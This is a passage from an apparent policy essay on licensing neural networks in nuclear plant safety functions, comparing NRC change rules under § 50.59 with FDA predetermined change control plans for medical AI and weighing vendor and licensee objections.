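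According to the NRC, the July proposal would change § 50.59 in two ways. Licensees could use numerical risk results to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods of evaluation without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating models and quantifying their uncertainty. The first change would make the allowance for unfamiliar demands more important, because a licensee that left it out could underestimate the increase. The second could apply to a physics simulator, or perhaps to a network that imitates one, if the plant's safety analysis relied on it.

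On 20 November the NRC published a draft revision of Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22 and its supplement, which deal with digital upgrades under § 50.59. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the revision would remove language that seemed to bar licensees from using § 50.59 to modify or replace reactor protection systems and the systems that start emergency cooling. The NRC says this language "gave a mistaken impression". Comments are due 30 days after publication.

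The draft would not remove the eight criteria, and the report on it does not mention machine learning. The supplement describes how a licensee can use the design's features, the quality of the development process and operating experience to argue that a common-cause software failure is unlikely enough. For a neural network, each of these is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar inputs. A licensee might still conclude that it can install a network without approval, and NRC inspectors might examine that decision only afterwards. The final revision could prevent this by stating that new weights are a design change and that a record of steady operation does not count as experience of accidents.

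Some newer plants may follow a different process. The NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261 on 11 June (Federal Register, 2026). It endorses an industry method of evaluating changes at reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water and whose licensing relies more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment. The guide is voluntary, and a licensee must request an exemption to use its criteria instead of those in § 50.59. The notice does not mention AI. If a plant used this method for a network, the result would depend on the failure probability the engineers entered for it, so they would have to justify the demand profile again.

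### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with AI in medical devices. Manufacturers want to improve their models with new data, but a full review of every update would be slow. Congress explicitly authorised the FDA in 2022 to approve plans for future changes along with a device, and the agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

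In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan may need one. For example, a plan for software that finds lung nodules might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that each version meets fixed accuracy targets. It would not allow the manufacturer to change the software to detect a different disease.

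A similar plan for the margin estimator could cover retraining after each refuelling:

| Part of the plan | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New weights, from simulations of the new core, with the same seven inputs and 16 units |
| Data | The approved simulator version and the same list of accidents as before |
| Tests | All network tests in the earlier table, with results for each type of accident |
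| Acceptance | No estimate more than 3 points too high, and no new failure in a severe accident |
| If the new version fails | Keep the conventional rules in service and send the results to the NRC |
| Changes that still need approval | A new input, a larger network, a wider domain or a lower shutdown threshold |

The old version would be a poor backup because it was not trained on the new core. In medicine, by contrast, a hospital can often keep using the previous version while the manufacturer fixes the new one.

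The NRC could approve a procedure for retraining a model, much as it already approves methods for calculating reactor core limits. Since 1988 it has let licensees move limits that change with each fuel load out of their technical specifications and into a separate report. Licensees recalculate these limits with the approved methods and send the NRC the report, without requesting a licence amendment each time. However, an approved physics method stays the same from one fuel load to the next, while retraining produces a new function that the NRC has not reviewed.

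Medical experience is also a limited guide. A device may read thousands of scans a week, and biopsies or other tests later reveal many of its errors. The margin estimator would get almost no such feedback, so a nuclear plan would have to rely much more on testing before release and less on monitoring afterwards.

### Objections from vendors and licensees

The small size of the nuclear market is a good reason to match the demands on vendors to the consequences of failure. A company that sells image software to thousands of factories may not open its records or freeze its product for a few reactors, so strict demands could leave plants with fewer suppliers and older technology. A network that sorts maintenance reports does not need independent statistical tests. If no vendor will meet the demands for a network that can prevent a shutdown, that is a reason to use a conventional system.

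A vendor may be unwilling to share training data because the data may be its most valuable asset or belong to other customers. A licensee can still run tests without seeing the data, and the vendor can disclose ranges and known failures without handing over every case. An independent assessor can inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, as UK licensees arrange for smart instruments. The NRC can also review trade secrets and withhold them from the public. These measures do not help if the vendor does not know what is in a pre-trained model.

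Licensees may object to the cost of repeating so many tests. If several plants use the same network, they could share the cost, and a common set of simulated accidents would make each retraining cheaper. Each plant would still need tests for its own fuel, pumps and sensors. The plants should keep some of the shared tests secret from the vendor.

I expect engineers to object most strongly that strict change control can keep a known flaw in service. If a retrained network corrects a dangerous error, a year of tests and reviews prolongs the risk from that error. A pre-agreed plan would shorten the delay, and in the meantime the licensee can remove the affected region from the input domain and rely on the conventional rule there. If no conventional rule can take over, the plant depends too heavily on the network to keep running normally while it waits for the new version, and should shut down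 or reduce power until the tests are complete.
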